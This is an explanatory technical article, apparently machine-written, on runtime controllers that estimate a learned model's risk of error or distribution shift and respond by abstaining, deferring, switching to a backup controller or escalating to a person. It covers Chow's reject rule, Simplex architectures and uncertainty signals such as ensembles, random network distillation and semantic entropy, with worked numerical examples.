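# Controllers that limit extrapolation or change mode when a model's estimated risk rises

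## What these controllers do and what they are made of

A learned model, such as an image classifier, a language model or a neural network that steers a robot, produces an output for every input, including unfamiliar ones, but it is usually most accurate on inputs that resemble its training data. Engineers therefore add controllers that estimate, while the system is running, how likely the model is to be wrong or unsafe, and change the system's behaviour when the estimate rises. The system may withhold an answer, call in a person, hand a vehicle over to a simpler program, or avoid actions that nobody has tried. The base model is the learned model or policy whose outputs the controller can accept, limit or replace. The risk signal is the number that should rise when the base model is more likely to fail.

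### Why a good model fails on unfamiliar data

Suppose an engineer wants to predict a car's braking distance from its speed and has three measurements, all from town driving: 4 metres at 8 metres per second, 6.25 metres at 10, and 9 metres at 12. The straight line that fits these points best, in the sense of the smallest sum of squared errors, is

d = 1.25v − 6.08

where v is the speed and d the distance. The true relation, for a car that brakes at a constant 8 metres per second squared, is d = v²/16. Between 8 and 12 metres per second the line is never more than 17 centimetres off, and a test on fresh measurements from the same streets would rate it excellent. At 30 metres per second, a motorway speed, the line gives 31 metres and the car needs 56. At 4 metres per second it gives minus 1 metre. The negative distance at least looks absurd. The 31 metres looks like any other prediction.

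Extrapolation means producing outputs for inputs or actions that the training data do not cover, as the line does at 30 metres per second. It is easy to see where the data end when there is one input variable, but much harder when the input is a photograph with many thousands of pixel values.

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to predict, lists several sources of unfamiliar inputs: training sets that omit some situations, inputs an adversary designed to mislead the model, outliers such as readings from a broken sensor, and gradual drift in the world. Drift is one form of distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to train or calibrate a model and the data it now receives.

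A distribution can shift without any extrapolation. If rain halves the car's grip, the braking distance at 10 metres per second doubles, even though that speed is well inside the training range. No single input is unusual, so a controller that only checks whether the speed is within that range will miss the change.

Uncertainty also comes in two kinds. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. For example, the engineer could do a few test runs at 30 metres per second to find out how far off the line is. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the thing predicted, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce it. If the engineer's records mix wet and dry days without labelling them, the distances at 10 metres per second will scatter however many rows the file has. Adding a column for the state of the road would help explain the scatter,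 so what counts as random depends partly on what the engineer records.

Hendrickx and colleagues make a similar distinction between two reasons to reject an input. In novelty rejection, the input is too unlike the training examples. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot recover the right answer in some region, either because the classes overlap there or because the model has the wrong form. A model of the wrong form is hard to classify as either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty, because its error comes from missing knowledge but more data alone will not remove it. For example, if the engineer adds the true distance at 30 metres per second and fits a new straight line, that line overshoots by 6 metres at 20 metres per second, because no straight line can follow a curve.

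### The loop

Most of these controllers have the same structure, with four parts and often a fifth:

1. The base model receives an input x and proposes an output h(x).
2. A risk signal s(x) scores the situation. It may depend on the input, on the proposed output, on the model's internal state or on the state of a machine that the model steers.
3. A decision rule turns the signal into a choice. The simplest rule compares s(x) with a threshold τ, the value at which the controller changes its response.
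4. The response follows. If s(x) ≤ τ, the system uses h(x). Otherwise it does something else, often by way of a fallback: the action, controller, model or person that takes over.
5. In some systems, feedback about what happened then adjusts the threshold, the signal or the base model.

*A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical question-answering system that receives a chest X-ray and a question about what it shows. The system can answer directly, retrieve earlier cases, defer to a stronger specialist model, or abstain. The numbers here are invented to illustrate the loop. The base model assigns a probability of 0.58 to pneumonia, 0.35 to fluid around the lung and 0.07 to everything else. The risk signal is one minus the highest probability, here 0.42. The system answers if the signal is below 0.10,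 defers if it is between 0.10 and 0.50, and abstains if it is above 0.50, so it sends the X-ray to the specialist model. That model assigns 0.97 to fluid, which gives a signal of 0.03, and the system answers. A radiologist later reviews a sample of the answers, and if too many are wrong, the hospital lowers the thresholds.

The signal is the weak point in this chain. If unfamiliar images from a new scanner led the base model to assign a probability of 0.99 to the wrong finding, the signal would be 0.01 and the controller would not catch the error.

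The source of the signal therefore matters. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish a separated rejector, which uses only the input and filters it before the base model runs, from a dependent rejector, which also uses the base model's output. A separated rejector could detect that the new scanner's images differ from the training images. But it has no information about where the base model tends to go wrong, so in practice engineers use it almost only to detect novel inputs. A dependent rejector can catch ambiguous cases, but it is only as good as the confidence score it relies on. An integrated rejector is a single model trained to both predict and reject, which can improve both but usually requires a new training algorithm.

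In machine control, the base model need not be learned, and the signal need not measure its confidence. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic collision-avoidance system, on the jets since late 2014, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system computed its signal from the danger of hitting the ground and did not need to estimate the pilot's condition. Such a mechanism works the same way whether a person, a conventional program or a neural network is flying.

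### The responses

| Response | What the system does when the signal rises | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Declines to give an answer or take an action | Answers that would have been right |
| Spend more computation | Tries again, reasons for longer or looks up evidence | Time and computing cost |
| Change model | Passes the input to a stronger or more specialised model | Money and delay |
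| Use a backup controller | Hands the machine to a simpler, better-understood program | Performance |
| Ask a person | Sends the case to an expert or operator | The person's time and attention |
| Penalise unfamiliar options | Lowers the estimated value of an option in proportion to its uncertainty (pessimism) | Good options that happen to be unfamiliar |
| Change exploration | Tries fewer new actions where mistakes are costly, or more where they are cheap | Speed of learning, or results in the short run |

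Real systems combine these responses. The X-ray system switches models when the signal is moderate and abstains when it is high. Unlike the other responses, penalties and changes in exploration affect how a system chooses or learns its actions, before there is a finished proposal to accept or refuse.

### Hard switching and gradual adjustment

A controller can change the system's behaviour all at once or by degrees. For two programs that steer the same machine, one formula covers both cases:

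u = w · u_base + (1 − w) · u_backup

Here u is the command that reaches the motors, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. Hard switching keeps w at 1 until the signal crosses the threshold, then sets it to 0. Gradual adjustment uses values in between.

Switching suddenly between controllers can itself cause harm. In *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Harstell and colleagues (2019) give the example of a pacemaker, where a jump from 65 to 120 beats per minute between two controllers can make a patient dizzy. They built a small car whose steering blends commands from a neural network and a conventional lane-detection program, with weights set by a reinforcement-learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and reward). The car left its track 60% less often than it did under the neural network alone, and it drove faster. This comparison does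 not show whether blending works better than switching between the two controllers. Ramakrishna and colleagues also restrict the method to systems that can tolerate occasional violations of their limits. This restriction makes sense because averaging two safe commands can produce an unsafe one, such as steering into a tree when one program would pass it on the left and the other on the right.

Another gradual method alters the base model's command only as far as safety requires. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that search for the safe command closest to the desired one, so a small danger leads to a small correction.

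Where the system chooses among options, the controller usually adjusts a caution parameter λ, which makes decisions more conservative as it rises. Each option's score might be its estimated value minus λ times its uncertainty. For example, option A could have value 10 and uncertainty 4, and option B value 8 and uncertainty 1. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 8 and 7.5, so the system chooses A. At λ = 1 they are 6 and 7, so it chooses B. The choice flips at λ = 2/3, so a smooth change in the parameter can produce an abrupt change in what the system does.

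Hard switching is easy to inspect because one known component is in control at any moment. It also needs a rule for returning to the primary controller. In Hobbs and colleagues' terms, a latched system stays with the backup until it meets a specified release condition, while an unlatched system returns to the primary controller as soon as the machine is back in a safe state. An unlatched system makes more use of the better controller, but it may switch back and forth near the boundary of the safe states.

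### Two origins

The reject option for classifiers grew out of office automation. In 1957 C. K. Chow, then at the Burroughs Corporation, analysed machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn printing and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous. A simple safeguard was to compare the signal with every known character and reject it if the two best matches were too close. Chow then derived the optimal system by assigning a loss to each outcome, highest for a misreading, lower for a rejection and lowest for a correct reading. The resulting machine has one channel for each character and one for rejection, and it picks the channel with the lowest expected loss. Chow's 1957 and 1970 papers are both reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

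Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived how the error rate falls as the rejection rate rises when a system rejects every pattern whose most probable class is below a probability threshold. In the ideal case, an engineer can calculate the error rate from the rejection curve without identifying any errors. Rejected patterns went to a second scan or manual inspection, so the idea included escalation and human review early on. The plot of errors against rejections is still in common use, according to *Classification with Reject Option* (2025). However, Chow's derivation assumes that the statistics of the characters and the noise are known, which is not the case for a model that extrapolates.

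The Simplex architecture for control software came from work on factories and weapons systems whose operators were afraid to make changes. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a plant that never adopted a proven improvement because the last attempt to modify the code had stopped production. Simplex pairs the new program with a trusted one that may perform worse but meets the same safety requirements. Running several copies of a program and taking a majority vote did not solve the problem. If engineers upgrade only a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote them, and if they upgrade a majority, a bug brings the system down. Sha and colleagues demonstrated Simplex on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright, and invited the audience to put bugs of their choice into the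 control software. The trusted controller kept the pendulum's performance from getting worse.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the now usual names for the parts: an advanced controller, a baseline controller, and a decision module that switches to the baseline when the machine is about to leave its safe region. They add that machine learning makes this protection more important because it produces advanced controllers that nobody has verified. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, describes a well-known similar design in the Boeing 777, which backs up its sophisticated flight software with a secondary controller based on the older, simpler control laws of the 747.

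The two traditions measure risk differently. Chow's signal is the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong, while the Simplex signal is how close the machine is to a state from which the backup could not save it. A Simplex system can therefore cope with a base model that is extrapolating wildly and gives no sign of it. However, someone has to specify the dangers in advance and describe the machine's motion accurately, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees fail when the real machine departs far enough from its description. Chest X-rays and legal questions have no comparable region of safe states, which is why classifiers and language models rely mostly on signals like Chow's.

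### Too little caution and too much

A more cautious controller lets fewer errors through but makes less use of the model. Ramakrishna and colleagues remark that it is easy to build a perfectly safe controller by always using the backup, but then there is no point in building the better controller. Chow similarly observed in 1970 that rejection removes some errors but also discards some correct answers.

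Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 inputs right, and a controller abstains on the 150 inputs with the highest risk signal, which include 60 of the 100 errors. Coverage, the share of inputs the system answers, falls to 85%. Selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs, falls from 10% to 4.7%. The controller also withholds 90 correct answers. If the signal were unrelated to errors, the 150 rejected inputs would contain about 15 errors, and selective risk would stay at about 10%.

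Whether the controller is worth using depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention. If an error does ten times as much harm, the controller cuts the total harm from 1,000 units to 550. If an error does only twice as much harm, the controller raises the total from 200 to 230, and the hospital or bank would do better not to use it at this threshold.

Jiang and colleagues set an upper limit on how much any controller can improve on the best fixed action, which is the single response that does best when the system applies it to every input. The average improvement cannot exceed the share of inputs on which some other response would do better, multiplied by the largest reduction in loss on any one of them. In a test on spam messages, that share was very small, and the fixed action had a loss of 0.0590, compared with 0.0591 for the best controller that judged each input separately.

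A finer decision rule can also do worse than a coarse one. On HallusionBench, a test of errors in reading images, judging each input separately gave the lowest loss, 0.897, compared with 0.909 for a rule that sorted inputs into a few groups and 1.000 for the best fixed action. On FOLIO, a test of logical reasoning, the grouping rule had the lowest loss, 0.720, compared with 0.752 for the fixed action and 0.755 for judging each input separately. There were only 203 FOLIO examples, and by the formula of Jiang and colleagues it would take about 1,900 to tell reliably whether judging each input separately helps or hurts on that test.

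## How uncertainty and distribution shift are measured

A risk signal only has to rank inputs well enough for a threshold to separate most failures from most harmless cases, so it does not have to be an accurate probability of failure.

### Grading a signal

At a given threshold, the detection rate is the share of failures that the controller flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate across all thresholds. The area under this curve, AUROC, equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher signal than a randomly chosen harmless input, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. If two failures have signals of 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless inputs have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure ranks higher in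 five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 0.83.

The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends on how common failures are, which AUROC does not take into account. Suppose 100,000 inputs include 100 dangerous ones, and a detector catches 95% of those and flags 2% of the rest. It raises 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones, so under 5% of its alarms are real. If 10,000 of the inputs were dangerous, the same detector would raise 9,500 true alarms and 1,800 false ones, so 84% would be real. For half of the alarms to be real in the first case, the false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.1%.

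Many published AUROC figures measure how well a signal separates unfamiliar data from familiar data, not wrong answers from right ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the common signals do not really measure unfamiliarity either. They measure whether the model is unsure which of its known labels to assign, or whether its internal features look unusual. A controller mainly needs to detect errors, so an alarm about scans from a new hospital is a false alarm if the model reads those scans correctly.

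### Predicted probability

A classifier computes a score f_k for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_r exp(f_r)

The simplest risk signal is one minus the model's highest predicted probability, as in the X-ray example. It adds almost no computation, because the model already produces that probability.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that uncertainty measured from softmax probabilities can fall to zero far from the training data. The theorem covers ReLU networks, a common type whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. An input that moves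 outward in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From there, in almost every direction, the gap between the top score and the others keeps growing, so the softmax probability of the top class approaches 1.

Suppose the gap between two classes' scores in the outermost region is 0.5x − 3. At x = 10 the gap is 2 and the probability is 0.88. At x = 30 the gap is 12 and the probability is 0.999994, even if no training example is nearby. Temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all scores by a constant, only slows this increase in probability. With a constant of 2, the probability at x = 30 is still 0.998.

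The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Some remedies change the network itself. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images, and *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class that dominates far from the data.

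Predicted probability also misses unfamiliar inputs that are less extreme. Li and colleagues tested 14 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, signals computed from the class scores also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The signals also rise for harmless reasons. A familiar photograph that shows several objects has more than one right label, so its probabilities spread out. The AUROC for telling such photographs from unfamiliar ones was only about 0.6.

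### Disagreement in an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train separately for the same task, usually from different random starting weights. For classifiers, the usual measure of disagreement is

disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is entropy, which measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. If one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and each member's own prediction has 0.47, so the disagreement is 0.53 bits. If both members give 0.5 and 0.5, the disagreement is zero, because they agree that the case is ambiguous. Engineers therefore use disagreement to estimate epistemic uncertainty. An ensemble of K members needs K training runs and K evaluations of every input, as *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026)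 points out, and it never compares the input with the training data.

Ensemble members can agree and still be wrong because they share data, architecture and training method. For example, an engineer fits a straight line to braking distances measured at 8, 10 and 12 metres per second, and two colleagues fit lines to measurements at 9, 10 and 11 and at 8, 9 and 11. The three lines predict braking distances of 31.4, 31.3 and 30.3 metres at 30 metres per second. These predictions differ by only about 1 metre, but all are about 25 metres too short.

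Neural networks can share errors in the same way. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), separately trained networks had different weights but computed nearly the same function, and they kept agreeing under shift while their errors grew. Disagreement can also be misleadingly large. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that where the training data don't determine a prediction, disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and its scale depends on a training option rather than on what the data leave unknown.

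Different language models share errors too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. According to *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a monitor that consistently makes the same error as the base model has no contradiction to detect.

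### Distance and density in a model's features

A network's features are the numbers in its last hidden layer, just before it computes the class scores. Engineers can store the average feature vector μ of each class and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features normally vary. The Mahalanobis distance of a new feature vector z from a class is

√((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input is from a class, scaling each direction by the standard deviation of the data. A deviation of 5 counts as 5 in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, and as 0.5 where it is 10. The signal is the distance to the nearest class. Setup takes one pass over the training data, and each input then needs only a short calculation.

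Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's features can fail because the network learns only the features that help with its own task. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the AUROC for detecting the dogs was 0.537. On ImageNet, keeping only the most useful feature directions improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the useful directions differed between unfamiliar datasets, so nobody can choose them in advance.

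A generative model can instead estimate the density of an input, meaning how readily the training distribution produces inputs like it, but low density is weak evidence of a shift. Suppose familiar data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new data follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. Under the familiar curve, 2 and −2 have the same density. But 2 is about seven times as likely under the new curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times less likely. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, detection improved steadily as they made the density model fit the familiar data worse.

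### Random network distillation

Random network distillation (RND) needs no class labels and no ensemble. Engineers create a target network g with random weights, which they never change, and train a predictor network f to reproduce g's outputs on the training data. The signal is the error that remains:

s(x) = ‖f(x) − g(x)‖² / m

where m is the number of outputs. The error should be small on familiar inputs and large elsewhere. The method costs one extra training run and two extra network evaluations per input.

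Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, show a case where the error is small in the wrong place. They trained the predictor on points arranged in a ring. The error was high in some areas outside the ring, but it stayed low in the empty middle. To explain this, they split the target function into patterns, some of them easy for the predictor to learn and some hard. Pattern i contributes to the error in proportion to

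(c / (e_i + c))² · q_i

where e_i measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern, q_i is how much of it the target contains, and c is a small constant. With c = 0.01, an easy pattern (e = 1) keeps about 0.01% of its strength and a hard one (e = 0.001) keeps 83%. The hard patterns therefore carry the signal. But a random target with the same architecture as the predictor contains little of them, so there is almost no error left to measure.

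Jeong and colleagues replaced the random target network with waves whose typical frequency the engineer can set. In a reinforcement-learning method that penalises unfamiliar actions, this raised the average score on 18 simulated locomotion datasets from 82.5 to 87.8. However, a target with too much fine detail makes noise look like novelty. By their formula, if ten of the inputs are pure noise as large as the target's length scale, the similarity between two readings of the same state falls from 1 to 0.004.

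The signal can also disappear. In *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026), the input was only 44 numbers describing the agent's own state. The predictor matched the target almost at once, so the signal was nearly constant.

### Tests over a stream of inputs

A test over a stream adds up evidence from many inputs, so it can detect a change that is too small to see in any one of them. A standard version, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total

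S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + s_t − k)

where s_t is the latest signal and k is slightly above the signal's normal average. Suppose that the normal average is 0.10, k is 0.12 and the alarm sounds when S reaches 0.6. In normal operation S stays near zero. If the average rises to 0.15, S grows by 0.03 per input, and the alarm comes after about 20 inputs. The computation is trivial, and the real cost is the delay.

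The changes this test can miss depend on which quantities it sums. In the rain example, the change shows up in the prediction errors but not in the speeds. But calculating prediction errors requires the true outcome, which a robot observes a moment later and a hospital may not learn for weeks.

Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, found a hidden change in data from an air-quality sensor in an Italian city. They trained models on readings from before December and tested them on winter readings. At most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input, but cold weather and sensor ageing had changed how the readings related to the true carbon monoxide level. A Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training points, gave 95%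 intervals that contained the true value only 69–74% of the time from December to March.

### How signals hold up under shift

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering datasets. Each method had to produce intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. The researchers measured set coverage, the share of intervals that actually contained the true value, first on data like the training data and then under severe shift, such as concrete that was older, or ships that were faster, than any in the training set. Average coverage ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 on familiar data. Under severe shift, it fell to between 0.40 and 0.75 for the 11 methods that always gave an interval.

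The methods failed in different ways. Models built from decision trees predict a constant value beyond their training range. For buildings with more glass than any in the training data, two of them predicted an average heating load of 22.8 kilowatt-hours per square metre, the value they had learned for the most glazed training buildings. The true average was 25.4, and almost none of the tree-based intervals contained the true value. Gaussian processes did better by giving very wide intervals, averaging more than half the range of the data.

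The neural network ensemble's intervals were still wider where its errors were larger, with a median rank correlation of 0.65, but they were often too narrow, containing the true value only 60% of the time. A controller could still use the interval widths to pick out the worst cases, but a threshold chosen on the old data would miss too many errors.

Image models show a similar pattern. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) added strong noise and blur to images in which a model had to outline objects. The overlap between the predicted and true outlines fell from 0.764 to 0.186, while the AUROC of the uncertainty signal fell only from 0.765 to 0.655. The signal still ranked errors better than chance, but this was of little use because most pixels were wrong, and rejecting the most uncertain ones left many errors behind.

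How strongly an uncertainty signal reacts to distribution shift also depends on the model's architecture. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested object detectors on pictures of tattoos instead of ordinary photographs. One detector lost about 76% of its accuracy, and the entropy of its predictions rose from 0.80 to 1.57. Another lost 69%, but its entropy barely changed.

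### Combining two signals to predict robot failures

Each signal has its own blind spots and false alarms, so some controllers combine several. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes FIPER, which predicts failures of robots that learn from human demonstrations. It needs 10 to 50 successful runs per task and no examples of failure.

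FIPER computes two signals. The first is RND on the features that the robot's own network extracts from camera images and joint positions. The second is the entropy of the robot's planned actions. The system samples a batch of short action sequences for the current situation, sorts the predicted positions into bins at each future step, and adds up the entropies across steps. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on either side has a high variance in its plans, but it is not uncertain if each plan clearly follows one route.

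FIPER adds up each signal over a sliding window and raises an alarm only when both totals exceed their thresholds. Neither signal is enough alone, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene and can briefly hesitate in a familiar one. Across three simulated and two real tasks, FIPER's balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rate and the share of successful runs left unflagged) was 0.78, compared with 0.67 for the observation signal alone, 0.74 for the action signal alone and 0.69 for the best earlier method. FIPER caught 92% of the failures, on average 30% of the way through the run. When either signal could trigger the alarm by itself, it caught every failure but also flagged 95% of the successful runs.

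FIPER flagged 35% of the successful runs even when it required both signals. Römer and colleagues prove an upper limit on false alarms in familiar conditions, but the proof does not cover the type of threshold used for these results. With a threshold type that the proof covers, FIPER caught 72% of failures and flagged 16% of successes. Römer and colleagues also chose each method's window length and threshold type by its results on these same tasks, so all the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

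### Different corrections for noise and changed dynamics

FIPER uses its two signals to make one decision, whereas *TRIAGE* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) gives each signal its own correction. Kumar and colleagues simulate a robot arm that lifts a cube while its sensors become noisy, the cube becomes heavier, or both. For sensor noise, which they class as aleatoric, the signal is the Mahalanobis distance of the current observation from normal ones, and the correction is to average five fresh readings. For changed dynamics, which they class as epistemic, the signal is an ensemble's error in predicting how the observation will change after each action, and the correction is to make every movement 30% weaker. They trained the ensemble on both clean and noisy observations so that sensor noise alone would rarely trigger it.

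The table gives the percentage of successful lifts in 1,000 attempts per condition.

| Response | No disturbance | Sensor noise | Cube twice as heavy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 63.8 | 72.4 | 44.6 |
| Both corrections when either signal is high | 96.8 | 80.6 | 70.1 | 59.4 |
| Only the matching correction | 99.6 | 94.2 | 84.2 | 80.4 |

With a heavier cube, applying both corrections was worse than applying neither. Resampling readings that were already accurate introduced small errors, which outweighed the benefit of gentler movements.

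The gains under sensor noise depend on fresh readings that the simulator produces from the arm's true state. A real controller would not have access to that state and would need a filter, which might work less well. The labels are also imprecise, because a cube in an unfamiliar position could raise the Mahalanobis distance too, and averaging more readings would not help with that. Prediction errors were five to ten times larger in continuous operation than on the stored data, so the dynamics signal fired on more than 98% of normal steps at the original threshold. Kumar and colleagues fixed this by resetting the threshold after 300 steps of normal operation.

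### Signals for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Anyone with access to these probabilities can estimate the model's uncertainty from the probabilities of the chosen tokens, or from the entropy at each step, with almost no extra computation. However, these measures capture uncertainty about the next token rather than about the facts. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that an honest "I don't know" can have the same low entropy as a confident correct answer.

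Probability can also be split between different wordings of the same answer. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined false answers from nine models and found that in 16% to 47% of them, depending on the model, the right concept had a probability of at least 0.2. Because that probability was divided among several spellings or names, a wrong answer with a single dominant token could be chosen instead.

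Semantic entropy measures uncertainty over meanings instead. In the procedure that *HalluScan* (2026) describes, the system samples K answers to the same question and uses a second model to group answers that imply each other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, the signal is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which a small model answered D to a multiple-choice question, with zero token entropy, when the correct answer was B. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, so the four groups had shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the semantic entropy was 1.92 bits. Measuring semantic entropy requires generating several full answers per question and comparing them.

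Semantic entropy misses errors that the model makes consistently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that on some datasets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all samples agreed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on the models' internal activity.

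Asking a model how confident it is takes only a few tokens, but the confidence it states is usually too high. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites a study in which stated confidence exceeded actual accuracy in every model tested. It attributes this to scoring that counts answers only as right or wrong, which rewards guessing over admitting doubt.

Training can improve self-assessment. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem or pass it to a stronger system. They graded these decisions with macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to both kinds of decision. For a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the trained self-assessment scored 0.80, compared with 0.78 for agreement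 among five sampled answers, 0.76 for the lowest token probability in a single answer, and 0.75 for semantic entropy. Sampling five answers therefore added almost nothing to the signal from one in this test. The trained model used about 151 tokens to decide, without having to write a solution first.

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads a model's internal activity h and outputs a probability of error such as σ(w·h + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Engineers fit w and b on examples labelled as right or wrong. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) found that running a probe takes very little time compared with generating the answer. A probe can also read the activity of a model other than the one that wrote the answer. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), a second, open model (the observer) processes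 the finished answer and the probe reads the observer's activity, so the method also works on closed models. But each probe is fitted to one observer, one layer and one numeric precision, and changing the observer requires collecting new activity and fitting a new probe.

Probes can also fail when the text differs from what they were fitted on, though *HACK* (2025) found that probes fitted under one style of prompt still worked under others. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a probe direction had an AUROC of 0.943 on prepared pairs of true and false examples but only 0.477, no better than chance, on text the model had generated itself.

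## Setting a threshold for abstaining

If the risk signal is a reliable probability of error, engineers can calculate the right threshold from how harmful errors and abstentions are. Otherwise, they have to set it by counting errors on labelled examples.

### Chow's rule

Let a wrong answer cost 1, an abstention cost c and a right answer cost nothing. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average, while abstaining always costs c. Answering is therefore at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, which gives Chow's rule: answer only if

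p ≥ 1 − c

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a misread cheque costs a bank 50 euros and a manual check costs 10, then c = 0.2 and the system should answer only when p is at least 0.8. An answer with p = 0.9 has an expected cost of 5 euros, half that of a manual check. At the same c, the system should abstain on the X-ray reading with p = 0.58, because its probability of error is 0.42. With two classes, the more probable one always has p of at least 0.5, so the system never abstains if c is above 0.5.

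The rule gives the lowest expected loss only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that answers with p = 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Suppose an overconfident model assigns 0.9 to answers that are right only 70% of the time. The system gives these answers at an average loss of 0.3, although the loss from abstaining would be 0.2. If the model is underconfident, the system withholds answers worth giving.

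Moving the threshold can correct this if a higher p still means a higher chance of being right. For example, if answers with p = 0.93 are right 80% of the time, the threshold for c = 0.2 should be 0.93. But no single threshold works if a p of 0.93 means 95% accuracy on one kind of input and 60% on another.

The costs are also hard to specify, and setting them gives no advance control over how often the system abstains, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out. Engineers often set a minimum coverage or a maximum error rate instead.

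### The risk-coverage curve

For a signal s and a threshold τ, coverage and selective risk are

coverage(τ) = P(s(X) ≤ τ)

R(τ) = P(answer is wrong | s(X) ≤ τ)

Each threshold gives one value of selective risk and one of coverage, and plotting these pairs for all thresholds gives the risk-coverage curve. In an example with ten inputs sorted from the lowest signal to the highest, the model gets the second, seventh, ninth and tenth wrong.

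| Coverage | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective risk | 0% | 50% | 25% | 17% | 25% | 40% |

Selective risk usually falls as the system answers less often, but it can rise. In one set of ten cases, cutting coverage from 60% to 20% raises the risk from 17% to 50%, because the system discards four correct answers and keeps a wrong answer that it gave with high confidence.

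### Certifying one threshold

An engineer picks a threshold in advance and tries it on a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples kept out of training. Suppose the system answers 500 of the inputs and gets 10 wrong. The observed selective risk, the error rate among answered inputs, is 2%, but the true rate could be higher because this sample may have produced fewer errors by chance.

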